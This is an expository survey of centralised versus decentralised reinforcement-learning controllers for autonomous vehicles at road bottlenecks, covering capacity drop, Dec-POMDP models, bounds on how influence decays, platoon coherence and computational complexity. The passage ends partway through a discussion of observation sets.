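# Centralised and decentralised coordination of learned autonomous-vehicle controllers

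## Learned vehicle controllers and the ways they can share information

Control of a group of autonomous vehicles on the same road can be centralised or decentralised. A centralised controller may choose each vehicle's action using the full state, meaning the positions, speeds and other features of all vehicles in the scene. Under decentralised control, each vehicle acts only on its local observation, meaning what it can sense for itself, usually the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Researchers train both kinds of controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score, and apply them to merges, junctions and roads that lose lanes.

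Most of this work concerns mixed traffic, in which controlled autonomous vehicles share the road with human-driven ones. The penetration rate is the fraction of vehicles that are autonomous and controlled. The usual performance measure is throughput, the number of vehicles leaving a road section, given per hour or as a percentage of the vehicles arriving. Observing the whole scene requires roadside cameras or radio links, whereas many cars already have radar that detects nearby vehicles, so it matters how much throughput a controller loses when its vehicles observe only what is near them.

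### A road that narrows from four lanes to one

Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, simulate a road whose four lanes merge into two and then one. It is a scaled-down model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where fifteen lanes narrow to eight and then five. They filled the road with simulated human drivers and raised the inflow in steps from 400 to 3,500 vehicles an hour. Congestion never formed below 2,300 vehicles an hour but almost always formed above 2,500, and it then lasted until the inflow had been low for a long time. They report that the uncontrolled road carries about 1,550 vehicles an hour once congested, roughly a third less than just before it jams.

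Once a queue forms at a bottleneck, fewer vehicles leave the bottleneck per hour than just before, a loss traffic engineers call capacity drop. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, trace the loss to drivers who brake and then respond late when the vehicle ahead speeds up again. The gap that opens in front of them passes through the bottleneck as unused road. In drone footage of an expressway in Nanjing, two drivers in one platoon started about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds late. Any driver can hesitate like this on occasion, not just a fixed group of timid ones. Drivers who move into a faster lane also open gaps when they cannot match its speed at once.

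Han and colleagues report field measurements of the capacity drop ranging from 3% to 18% at different bottlenecks. Hattori and Wada (2025), in *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks*, put the typical figure on expressways at about 10%. In their model, the drop comes only from a limit on how fast vehicles accelerate. A road narrowing from two lanes to one loses 26% of its capacity, while one narrowing from four to three loses 16%. If the maximum acceleration falls from 2 to 0.2 metres per second squared, the loss on the two-lane road rises to 52%. The reduced flow is also stable, and traffic in their base case settles into it after about 35 seconds whatever its starting speed. A test road that ends in a single lane is therefore a harsh case, and a controller that prevents the drop has more to gain there than on a wide motorway.

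Some economists doubt that flow drops on ordinary highways when a queue forms at a bottleneck. Anderson and Davis (2018), in *Two Empirical Tests of Hypercongestion*, measured flow downstream of three Californian bottlenecks in five-minute periods over hundreds of days. Flow did not fall when the queue formed or as the queue grew. They concede that by an earlier count 16 of 17 papers had found a drop, with a median of 10%. Anupriya, Graham and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways*, reply that economists treat the curve relating speed to flow as a supply curve, which assumes steady traffic, and congested traffic is seldom steady. That objection is weaker against Anderson and Davis's comparison of flow before and after the queue forms, because the comparison doesn't need a supply curve. Most of the evidence still favours a drop,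 but perhaps not at every site. The simulated bottleneck has a large drop, whereas holding vehicles back gains nothing at a site without one.

Where the drop does occur, the remedy is to keep the inflow below the critical value. A traffic light can do this, and so can an autonomous vehicle, because the human drivers behind it must wait when it does. Vinitsky and colleagues call such vehicles mobile metering infrastructure. They disabled lane changing on their road so that human drivers could not go around a waiting vehicle. At a penetration rate p, each autonomous vehicle has on average 1/p − 1 human-driven vehicles behind it, or nine at 10% and four at 20%.

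They assume, for illustration, that the narrow part jams whenever more than eleven vehicles enter it. When 10% of vehicles are autonomous, two autonomous vehicles and their followers make twenty vehicles, so one group must wait until the other is nearly through. At 20%, the two groups total ten and can go together. What each autonomous vehicle should do depends on what the other does and how many vehicles are already inside, and it may not be able to see either.

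### How a controller learns

A learned controller is a function, called a policy, that maps an observation to an action. It is nearly always a neural network. Each autonomous vehicle on the Bay Bridge road observes its own speed and position, how long it has been standing still, and, in the version with local sensing only, the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in every lane. Its action is an acceleration. *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving* (Yan, König and Burgard, 2024) uses the same four-to-two-to-one layout for training, but with a coarser set of actions. Once a second, each vehicle either changes lane to the left or right or picks one of four target speeds between standstill and the speed limit, and the simulator handles the fine steering and braking.

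After every step the environment returns a reward. Vinitsky and colleagues count the vehicles that left the road in that step, divide by 50, and give the result to all the autonomous vehicles alike. Yan and colleagues also count the travel time of each vehicle that gets through, so that the controller weighs fairness as well as flow. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

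J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ matters on this road, because a vehicle that enters the bottleneck may wait more than 20 steps for any reward that its decision earned. With γ = 0.9 a reward 20 steps away keeps 12% of its value, and with γ = 0.99 it keeps 82%.

One of the simplest learning rules, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives as a starting point for others, adjusts the network's weights θ after each run:

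θ ← θ + α γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ).

Here aₜ is the action the vehicle took on observation oₜ, Gₜ is the discounted reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The rule makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that came after it. Since Gₜ varies widely from run to run, most current methods compare it with an estimate from a critic, a second network used only in training.

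A shared reward gives a vehicle little information about how its own actions affected the result. *An Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schmidt, Brosig and colleagues, 2022) describes a global reward as easy to define but slow to learn from, and a separate reward for each vehicle as faster to learn from but hard to design. Learning is also difficult where the road narrows, because a jammed bottleneck clears only if many vehicles hold back for a while. A vehicle that holds back alone sees no benefit, so it has nothing to learn from.

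Vinitsky and colleagues found another problem, which they explain with two vehicles at the entrance. If both go, the road congests and the reward is 1. If one goes and the other waits, the reward is 2, and if both wait it is 0. But a vehicle that has left the road collects no more reward, so the one that goes gets 0 and the one that waits gets 2. This gives vehicles an incentive to wait for ever. Their solution is to send departing vehicles back to the entrance during training but not in tests. Yan and colleagues object that vehicles could then learn to predict when the others will reappear, which is impossible on a real road.

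Most of these controllers use parameter sharing, in which all vehicles run copies of one trained network, each on its own input. Schmidt and colleagues note that this leaves fewer weights to train and lets every vehicle's experience improve the same network. The copies still behave differently because each has a different view of the road. Sharing weights does not involve any exchange of information between the copies while they drive.

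Training takes a great deal of trial and error, and a half-trained policy would cause expensive accidents on a real motorway. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for training in simulators. The standard simulator for traffic flow is SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), which moves each vehicle separately over a road network. In the version that Vinitsky and colleagues used, simulated human drivers go as fast as permitted while keeping enough distance to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. Their experiments run through Flow, a library that connects SUMO to reinforcement-learning software. CityFlow runs about twenty times faster than SUMO and is suited to simulating whole cities. CARLA simulates three-dimensional scenes, cameras and laser scanners, and is more useful for studying a single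 car's perception than traffic throughput.

The weak spot in these simulations is how they model human drivers. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, observe that the popular simulators move surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trips. The rules reproduce aggregate patterns such as jams but miss much of the variation between drivers and within one driver, such as the hesitation seen in Nanjing. A simulated bottleneck may therefore lose capacity for different reasons than a real one, and a controller trained on it may learn to prevent the wrong causes.

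### The formal model

The standard model for several agents that share a goal but have different observations is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩ (he uses another letter for the observation sets). Its parts map onto the narrowing road as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the narrowing road |
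|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | the autonomous vehicles |
| S | the possible states | everything about every vehicle at one instant |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | accelerations, or the six options |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that state s′ follows state s when the agents together take actions a | vehicle physics and the behaviour of human drivers |
| R(s, a) | the reward, the same for all agents | vehicles leaving in this step |
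| Ωᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | its radar readings |
| O(a, s′, o) | the probability that the agents together observe o after actions a lead to s′ | sensor range and blind spots |
| H, γ | the number of steps, and the discount | the length of a run, and the weight on later rewards |

A vehicle's history hᵢ is the list of everything it has observed and done so far, and its local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action in light of that history. The whole group then acts according to the product

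π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ).

A central controller has no such restriction and can choose any joint action based on all the histories. The two vehicles at the entrance show how the product form can lower the reward. Suppose they share one network and receive identical observations, so each goes with probability p. The expected reward is p² × 1 + 2p(1 − p) × 2 = 4p − 3p², which peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3. A central controller that picks one vehicle to go gets 2 every time. But a vehicle usually knows which lane it is in, and if the vehicles learn in training to let the left lane go first, they get the full 2 without communicating. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on this kind of implicit coordination, in which vehicles use common knowledge to determine who goes next.

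Many controllers use only the current observation. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than those with a memory, though they do well when past observations add little information. Bay Bridge vehicles have a small amount of memory, added by hand, in the form of a timer that records how long they have stood still.

Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is infeasible for any realistic road because the worst-case computation grows doubly exponentially, so researchers train approximate policies instead. *A Multi-Agent Rollout Approach for Highway Bottleneck Decongestion in Mixed Autonomy* (2024) models a highway that narrows from three lanes to two as a Dec-POMDP, then updates the vehicles' policies one after another. A Dec-POMDP fits open roads imperfectly because its set of agents I is fixed, while real vehicles come and go. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by describing the whole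 scene with one entry per vehicle and allowing any number of entries.

### What can be central, and what can be local

Researchers use the word "decentralised" for several things. It can describe what a vehicle sees while driving, who chooses its action, or what information the training process may use. These three properties vary independently. In *Decentralized Cooperative Lane Changing at Freeway Weaving Areas*, Hou and Graf (2021) call their controller decentralised because learning and reward are local to each vehicle. Every vehicle receives the global state, however, so the controller is centralised by the definition given at the start.

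Whether a central computer or the individual vehicles choose the actions matters less than what each vehicle knows when it acts. Amato points out that if every agent sees the full state, a central solution can be divided among the vehicles without loss of performance, because each vehicle can compute the plan for the whole group and carry out its own part. Vehicles with the same policy and the same information act exactly as one computer would make them act. The definitions of centralised and decentralised used here are therefore based on information.

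Designers can train controllers in a simulator, which tracks every vehicle's position, so the learning process can use the full state even if the finished policy must run on local observations. Amato describes this arrangement, central training with local execution, as the most common in the wider field. Alternatively, each vehicle can learn from its own observations and rewards and treat the others as part of the environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too.

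In the most centralised design, one computer reads the positions of all vehicles on the narrowing road and sends a command to each autonomous one, so it can tell exactly one vehicle to go. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, and twenty vehicles with six options each have 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. The design also depends on the radio link, and Yan and colleagues name limited bandwidth and bad weather as obstacles to running such a system outside a simulator.

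Each vehicle can instead receive the full state and choose its own action. The network then outputs one vehicle's action at a time, so its action space does not grow with the number of vehicles, but it still needs data on distant vehicles. Roadside sensors can supply some of this data. Some versions of the Bay Bridge controller use an arrangement between full state and local observation, in which cameras or detectors in the road count the vehicles in the bottleneck and each vehicle senses the rest of its input itself.

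Vehicles can also share information with one another. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes links between vehicles from links to roadside equipment and to the cloud. An explicit message is a vector that one vehicle sends to another by radio. It may hold plain facts or numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control of CAVs in Mixed Traffic* (Cai and Bouroche) has vehicles share position and speed to keep a safe distance, and assumes that the links will sometimes fail. Other designs pass information inside an attention network, which lets one vehicle's internal representation draw on those of others without a designed message.

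Controllers that rely only on local sensing need no radio. The controller in *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes only the relative position and speed of vehicles within a fixed area around it, and its reward combines throughput with terms for collisions and waiting. Such a vehicle can still infer something about the road ahead, since a stopped car at the entrance to the bottleneck probably means a jam. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that autonomous vehicles might even learn to signal to others through their speed and spacing.

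The best possible centralised controller performs at least as well as the best possible decentralised one on any road, because a controller with the full state can ignore whatever it does not need. However, training seldom finds the best possible controller, and a larger input can make training harder, so a trained centralised controller may perform worse than a trained decentralised one.

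## Estimating what distant information is worth before building anything

A designer can work out part of the value of distant information on paper. Take one road and one reward, and compare the best possible controller of each type. Let J_full be the highest expected reward with the full state, J_msg the highest when vehicles send one another messages, and J_local the highest when each vehicle acts on its local observation alone. Then

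J_full ≥ J_msg ≥ J_local.

A vehicle can ignore the messages it receives, so messages cannot lower the best achievable reward. They also cannot raise it above what a controller with the full state could achieve, because vehicles can only report what they have observed, now or earlier. A controller that knows the present state of everything on the road needs no reports about the past, since in a Dec-POMDP the future depends on the past only through the present state. These bounds assume free and instant delivery. A full state that arrives a second late may be worth less than fresh radar readings.

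*Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) describes centralised policies as a strict superset of local ones. Even so, the best centralised policy may perform no better than the best local one.

Trained controllers need not follow the ordering. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a chain of machines that affect their neighbours' health. Each machine acted on its own state, but during training its critic also received the states and actions of all machines within k places along the chain. When the critic could use only 16 numbers to describe that neighbourhood, the trained controllers scored 0.676 with k = 1 and 0.392 with k = 3. With 32 numbers, they scored about 0.676 for every k from 1 to 3. The extra information lowered the score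 only when the critic had too few numbers to represent it. If a full-state vehicle controller scores below a local one, the cause is therefore probably the training, since extra information cannot lower the best achievable score.

### Two vehicles that must choose who goes

One kind of loss can be calculated exactly for the two vehicles waiting at the entrance to the bottleneck. Their shared reward is 2 if one goes, 1 if both go and 0 if neither does. With one shared network and identical inputs, they average at most 4/3, a third less than the 2 they would get under central control. This maximum already allows each vehicle to randomise its choice independently.

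The vehicles in this example may know everything about the traffic, but they cannot tell themselves apart. A full-state input would leave the loss in place if it did not mark which entry describes the vehicle receiving it. Any reliable local cue removes the loss, such as the lane, the standstill timer, or a radar reading that shows which vehicle is a metre ahead.

An imperfect cue can still help. Suppose each vehicle reads "first" or "second" and goes only if it reads "first". With probability e the readings clash, and two firsts are as likely as two seconds. A clash earns 0.5 on average, so the expected reward is 2(1 − e) + 0.5e = 2 − 1.5e. This is 1.85 when e = 0.1 and stays above 4/3 as long as e is below 4/9.

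Separate networks can also break the tie. If one vehicle goes with probability x and the other with probability y, the expected reward is 2x + 2y − 3xy. This changes with x at the rate 2 − 3y, so the first vehicle gains by going less once the second goes more than two thirds of the time. Any small difference between them then grows in training until one always goes and the other always waits. If the vehicles share parameters and have no cue, no such difference can appear, and the expected reward stays at 4/3.

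Agents that learn separately can settle on a poor combination of actions. Zhang, Shi and colleagues give an example with two agents that earn 2 if both choose action a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If each chooses a less than a third of the time, each does better by choosing it even less often, and both end up choosing b, for half the possible reward. This happens even though each agent observes everything. A single learner that picks both actions together avoids this problem. A similar case on the road is a jam that clears only if several vehicles hold back at once.

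Missing information can also remove the gradient an agent learns from. In another of their examples, an agent chooses left or right without seeing whether its partner is in state L, R or M, and the team earns 1 whenever the partner is in L or R. Choosing left keeps the partner in L but sends it from R to M, while choosing right keeps it in R but sends it from L to M. If the agent chooses left and right with equal probability, the two effects cancel and the gradient is zero. The average reward is then 2/3, compared with 10/13 if the agent chooses left a quarter of the time and 1 if it always makes the same choice. Equal probabilities are the worst policy available, so a small random change to them would let the agent start improving again.

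### How fast influence fades along a line of vehicles

For vehicles farther apart than the neighbours in the two-vehicle example, the main theoretical tool is a bound on how much a distant agent can affect a given agent's reward. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) considers agents joined in a fixed network. Each agent's next state depends on its own action, its current state and the current states of its direct neighbours. Each agent chooses its action using only its own state and receives its own reward, between 0 and r. The team tries to maximise the average of these rewards. Two agents are k hops apart if the shortest path between them has k links.

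Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward that agent i can expect if the agents start in joint state s and take joint action a. Take a second starting point (s′, a′) that matches the first within k hops of agent i and differs in any way beyond. Then

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ c ρ^(k+1),

and this always holds with c = r/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ. The reason is that influence travels at most one hop per step. At step 0 agent i's own state and action are the same in both cases. At step 1 its state depends on agents one hop away, which also match, and so on up to step k. Its rewards can differ only from step k + 1 onwards, and everything it could earn from then on is worth at most γ^(k+1) r/(1 − γ).

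For r = 1 and γ = 0.98, an agent's total value is at most 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. At k = 10 the bound is 50 × 0.98¹¹, or about 40. The theorem therefore allows vehicles more than ten places away to change a vehicle's value by up to about 40 out of a possible 50, which is too loose a bound to give a designer much guidance.

| Discount γ | Largest possible value (r = 1) | Bound at 10 hops, as a share of that value | Hops needed to bring the share to 5% |
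|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 31% | 28 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 80% | 148 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% | 298 |

In a single lane with 20 metres of road per vehicle, 148 hops cover about three kilometres. A low discount factor would make the bound much tighter, but it would also make vehicles ignore the delayed rewards of waiting at a bottleneck.

The bound also depends on the simulator's time step. If a step lasts one second, γ = 0.98 discounts rewards by 2% a second. With steps of a tenth of a second, the same discount per second requires γ of about 0.998, and the bound at ten hops rises from 80% to 98% of the maximum. This happens with the same traffic because, in the proof, influence can pass one vehicle per step, which is now ten vehicles a second instead of one, faster than real drivers respond.

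This is an upper bound on influence, and the true effect may be far smaller. It also measures something slightly different from the value of information, because distant information is valuable only when it changes a vehicle's best action. A jam two kilometres ahead may delay a vehicle badly whatever it does, and then knowing about the jam has no value.

Qu and colleagues prove a faster rate for systems in which the effect of the starting state fades quickly. Suppose that, under any policy, the distribution of each agent's state and action approaches its long-run form at a rate μᵗ, with μ below 1. Then ρ falls to γμ, and c becomes 2c′r/(1 − γμ), where c′ is a constant from this condition. With γ = 0.98, μ = 0.8 and c′ = 1, the bound at ten hops drops from 40 to about 0.6. On the narrowing road, however, jams persist, so the effect of the starting state fades slowly. With μ = 0.99 the bound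 is about 48, no better than before. The result therefore helps least on roads with persistent jams, where controllers have the most to gain.

### What changes when the agents are moving vehicles

Qu and colleagues give traffic as an example, but the agents in it are road links with signals, which do not move. Vehicles overtake, merge and leave, so each vehicle's neighbours change from minute to minute. Vehicles also have continuous positions and speeds, whereas the theorem is stated for finite sets of states.

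*Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) models agents that depend on one another only when they are close, so each agent's neighbours change as the agents move. It gives three explicit policies for agents with a limited range of sight and shows that the best solution for such agents approaches the fully observed one exponentially fast as the range grows. A follow-up, *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025), extends the model to agents that obstruct one another's movement, for instance by colliding. This brings it closer to traffic, where a car's motion nearly always depends on the car in front. An exponential rate can still be slow, as the table shows, so the practical question is how far agents must see for a given horizon.

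The guaranteed decay is also weaker when a vehicle's policy responds to other vehicles. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*, let each agent observe others up to κ hops away. A change in one vehicle's state can then affect the action of a vehicle κ hops away within the same step, and physical interaction adds one more hop. This weakens the guaranteed decay from γ per hop to γ^(1/(κ+1)). If every vehicle responds to others up to five places away, influence can travel six hops per step, and the 148 hops in the table become almost 900. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) similarly shows that the exponent changes when neighbours' policies depend on one another, because differences spread faster. With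 full-state controllers, any vehicle can influence any other at once, and the argument gives no decay.

Wang and colleagues also handle continuous states and actions. Some of their results require (Δ − 1)ρ < 1, where Δ is at least 2 and no agent has more than Δ neighbours. This condition keeps the combined influence of all distant agents finite even if their number multiplies with every hop. It always holds for vehicles in single file, where Δ = 2. With six neighbours per vehicle, ρ would have to be below 0.2, far below 0.98. The condition is stricter than a road requires, because the number of vehicles at a given distance depends on the number of lanes and does not multiply.

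Related work uses the decay to shrink the critic. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs*, apply the bound to state values as well as state-action values, and use it to build compact critics for continuous problems. Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Meets Locality*, also discard variables within the neighbourhood. They start with the variables that directly enter an agent's reward, add the variables that affect those one step later, and repeat this k times. The remaining variables cannot affect the reward within k steps. The error is at most 2r/(1 − γ) × γ^(k+1), twice the original bound, so the method shrinks the critic's input but not the required radius.

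### The gap between local and central policies

A bound on influence does not directly say how much reward a team loses by acting locally. The algorithm of Qu and colleagues finds a local policy at which small changes bring almost no improvement, and such a policy may be far from the best. Zhang, Qu and colleagues go further and compare the best central policy with policies in which each agent acts on the states of others within k hops. Under certain conditions, some k-hop policy falls short of the best central one by at most

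r(4 − 3γ) / ((1 − γ)(4 − 5γ)) × 1/(k + 1)^μ,

where μ here measures how quickly the gap closes. It grows when agents interact more weakly and when the objective gives more weight to randomness.

The conditions rule out anything like driving. The discount γ must be below 0.8, and at 0.7 a reward 20 steps away keeps less than 0.1% of its value. The objective must also include a bonus for random choice, with weight τ at least 6r × (4 − 3γ)/(4 − 5γ) × A² × e, where A is the number of actions and e ≈ 2.718. For the six driving options, r = 1 and γ = 0.7, that minimum is about 2,200. A vehicle choosing uniformly at random would then receive a bonus of about 4,000 a step, against a driving reward of at most 1. The best policy is therefore almost random, so vehicles following it lose little by not seeing far.

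The interaction condition is just as demanding. An agent's next state can be influenced by each neighbour's state and by the agent's own state and action. The condition measures each influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and requires their sum to be below one half for every agent. A vehicle's next position depends almost entirely on its present position and speed, so its influence on itself alone is close to 1. The condition that Zhang, Shi and colleagues use for decay with undiscounted average rewards is also hard to meet, because it requires the same sum to be below 1.

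Zhang, Qu and colleagues think the limit on γ is a by-product of their proof, and in a simulated spreading process their algorithm still performed well when they went outside the proven range. They note that for linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard setting in control engineering, the gap shrinks exponentially with k. Local policies may well be nearly as good as central ones on many roads, but no theorem yet proves this for a jammed bottleneck.

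### Why long platoons drift out of shape

For a platoon, a line of vehicles that try to keep fixed places relative to one another, there is a proof that local feedback fails. Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011), in *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, study M identical vehicles. Each has an intended place that moves forward at a constant speed, and random pushes disturb all of them. Let yₖ be the distance of vehicle k from its intended place and zₖ the difference between its speed and the intended speed. Its acceleration is uₖ plus noise, and a typical controller is

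uₖ = g(yₖ₊₁ − yₖ) + g(yₖ₋₁ − yₖ) + f(zₖ₊₁ − zₖ) + f(zₖ₋₁ − zₖ) + g₀yₖ + f₀zₖ.

The terms in g and f are relative. They need only the gaps and speed differences to the vehicles ahead and behind, which radar can measure. The last two terms, with negative g₀ and f₀, are absolute and need a reference that all vehicles share, such as an agreed speed and timetable. To simplify the mathematics, the vehicles form a closed ring, so each has a neighbour on both sides.

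Two variances measure how well the platoon holds together. The first is for the gap between neighbouring vehicles, and the second is for how far vehicles stray from their places relative to the whole platoon. "Coherence" here refers to the second.

| What each vehicle measures | Variance of neighbouring gaps | Variance of the platoon's overall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position and relative speed | grows as M | grows as M³ |
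| One relative and the other absolute | bounded | grows as M |
| Absolute position and absolute speed | bounded | bounded |

The M³ comes from long waves. When the platoon is stretched at one end of the road and squeezed at the other, with a displacement of size A spread over M vehicles, neighbours differ by only about A/M. The pulls from ahead and behind nearly cancel, leaving a restoring force of order A/M². The damping also scales as 1/M². The wave's variance is inversely proportional to the product of the restoring and damping strengths, so it grows as M⁴, and averaging over M vehicles gives M³. With g and f both equal to β, and noise of unit strength, the variances of all the waves add up to about M³/(1440β²) per vehicle. For β = 1, the typical displacement is 0.8 units in a ring of 10 vehicles and 26 units in a ring of 100.

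In a simulation of 100 vehicles with relative feedback only, the whole platoon slowly stretched and contracted while the gaps between neighbours stayed fairly steady. Choosing better weights does not fix this. Bamieh and colleagues, who ran the simulation, prove that the same growth with M applies to every linear controller that has no memory, treats all vehicles alike, uses relative measurements from a fixed neighbourhood, responds equally to vehicles ahead and behind, and has a limit on control effort.

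Several changes weaken the limit. A speedometer and an agreed speed give each vehicle an absolute speed term, which reduces the growth from M³ to M. Air resistance has the same effect, since it slows fast vehicles more than slow ones. Satellite positioning and a common timetable would keep the variance bounded without vehicles needing each other's current states. Strengthening the response as the platoon grows also works in theory, but the required accelerations grow without limit. Bamieh and colleagues left open whether having vehicles follow different rules would improve coherence.

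Platoons also suffer from a separate problem, string instability, in which a disturbance to one vehicle grows as it passes down the line. *Exploiting Heterogeneity in the Decentralised Control of Platoons* (2024) explains why this happens when each vehicle follows only the one in front. Each vehicle multiplies the disturbance by a factor, and with identical controllers that factor exceeds 1 at some frequencies. If it is 1.1, the disturbance is almost seven times as large after 20 vehicles and about 14,000 times as large after 100. The accordion motion occurs even without string instability, and Bamieh and colleagues found no such amplification in a second simulation in which only the lead vehicle was disturbed.

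Using different controllers along the platoon can prevent string instability. In *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026), the strength of the response varies from vehicle to vehicle and grows more slowly than the platoon's length, yet disturbances do not build up. The design also uses radio links between adjacent vehicles.

Planning ahead also seems to help. *Design and Realization of a Benchmarking Testbed for Evaluating Autonomous Platooning Algorithms* (2024) reports that in a simulated platoon of 100 vehicles, linear feedback deteriorated with length until vehicles would crash unless the spacing was large. Distributed predictive control, in which each vehicle repeatedly plans its next few moves, did not perform significantly worse up to that length. This is compatible with the proof, which covers only linear controllers without memory.

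How much this matters for traffic depends on the task. Bamieh and colleagues think the accordion motion doesn't compromise safety but may reduce throughput. Lower throughput seems most likely when vehicles must reach a junction in exact time slots. The mixed-traffic problem differs from the one in the proof because vehicles that take turns at a bottleneck have no formation to keep, and at a penetration rate of 10% most of the cars between them have human drivers.

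The proof is consistent with influence fading over distance. A vehicle far away has only a small effect on any one vehicle's discounted reward, but small disturbances from all the vehicles in a platoon accumulate over an unlimited time. Which effect matters depends on the reward. For platoons whose cost is the sum of errors in neighbouring gaps, Bamieh and colleagues observe that the optimal controller uses the full state but gives distant vehicles exponentially less weight, and that the long slow waves persist. Distant information is nearly worthless under such a reward, but essential if the reward is for keeping the whole platoon in shape.

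### How hard it is to compute the best local controller

A designer who could compute J_local and J_full for the road in question could subtract them and would not need these bounds. J_full, at least, can be computed in principle. If every vehicle's state is known, a planner can work backwards from the last step and store one best joint action for each joint state. The work grows polynomially with the number of joint states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

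When a vehicle has only local observations, its action may depend on everything it has observed so far. Suppose there are only two possible observations and two possible actions at each step. A ten-step plan must specify an action for each of 1,023 possible histories, so one vehicle has 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible plans. Two vehicles have about 10⁶¹⁶ pairs of plans, and each extra step roughly squares that number.

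A better method cannot remove the difficulty in general. Bernstein and colleagues prove, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), that solving a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time if it is allowed to guess a solution and then check it. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and this does not depend on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP. With three or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete even if their observations together reveal the whole state. When the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable.

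The difficulty is that each agent must reason about what the others know. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a single agent with poor sensors can condense its history into one estimate of the current state, but several agents generally cannot, because the best action for each depends on what the others have observed and will therefore do.

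*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem becomes easier, dropping to NP-complete, if the agents' observations together reveal the state and no agent affects another's movements or observations. If the agents also share a single goal and have uniform costs, it can be solved in polynomial time. Vehicles in dense traffic meet none of these conditions for long, since a car that brakes forces the next one to brake. Worst-case results do not prove that the problem is hard for every road, and the go-or-wait example takes a few lines of algebra. But nobody has a practical way to compute J_local exactly for a road with dozens of vehicles, so researchers have to train both kinds of controller and compare them. The throughput gap they measure depends on both the value of the missing information and how well each controller learned.

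## Choosing what each vehicle observes

Before training, the designer of a controller must choose an observation function z, which takes the state s of the whole road and returns the numbers that vehicle i observes, oᵢ = z(s, i). *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) leaves the design of z to the researcher. Training adjusts the policy but cannot recover information that z leaves out.

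In most designs, each vehicle observes its nearest neighbours, up to a set number and distance. *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning* uses up to ten vehicles in front and five behind. *CoopDistill* (2026), a controller for junctions, uses six numbers to describe each of the four nearest vehicles within 80 metres. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trains cars to drive like people rather than to improve traffic flow. Each car observes up to 31 others within 50 metres, but 896 of its 1,124 inputs describe the shape of the road.

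Such lists have a fixed length because a simple neural network needs the same number of inputs every time, so designers fill empty places with zeros. A row of zeros could also describe a real vehicle at the observer's own position, so *CoopDistill* adds a flag to show whether a place is occupied. It also gives each vehicle the number of vehicles in the scene.

The bounds on how influence fades with distance are too loose to determine these numbers. Experiments that compare controllers trained on different observations provide better evidence.

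### Observation sets on the Bay Bridge road

Vinitsky and colleagues ran such an experiment on their Bay Bridge road in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2023. They argue that a vehicle with no estimate of how full the bottleneck is would have to be extremely cautious to prevent a jam. They defined three sets of observations.

| Set | Contents | Equipment needed outside the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
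| Radar | Speed and distance of the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in every lane | None except satellite positioning |
| Minimal | Speed and distance of the vehicle directly ahead, the number of vehicles in the bottleneck, and the waiting time that a hand-designed controller would choose | Cameras or detectors at the bottleneck |
| Aggregate | The number of vehicles in the bottleneck and the average speeds on three successive stretches of road | Cameras or detectors along the road |

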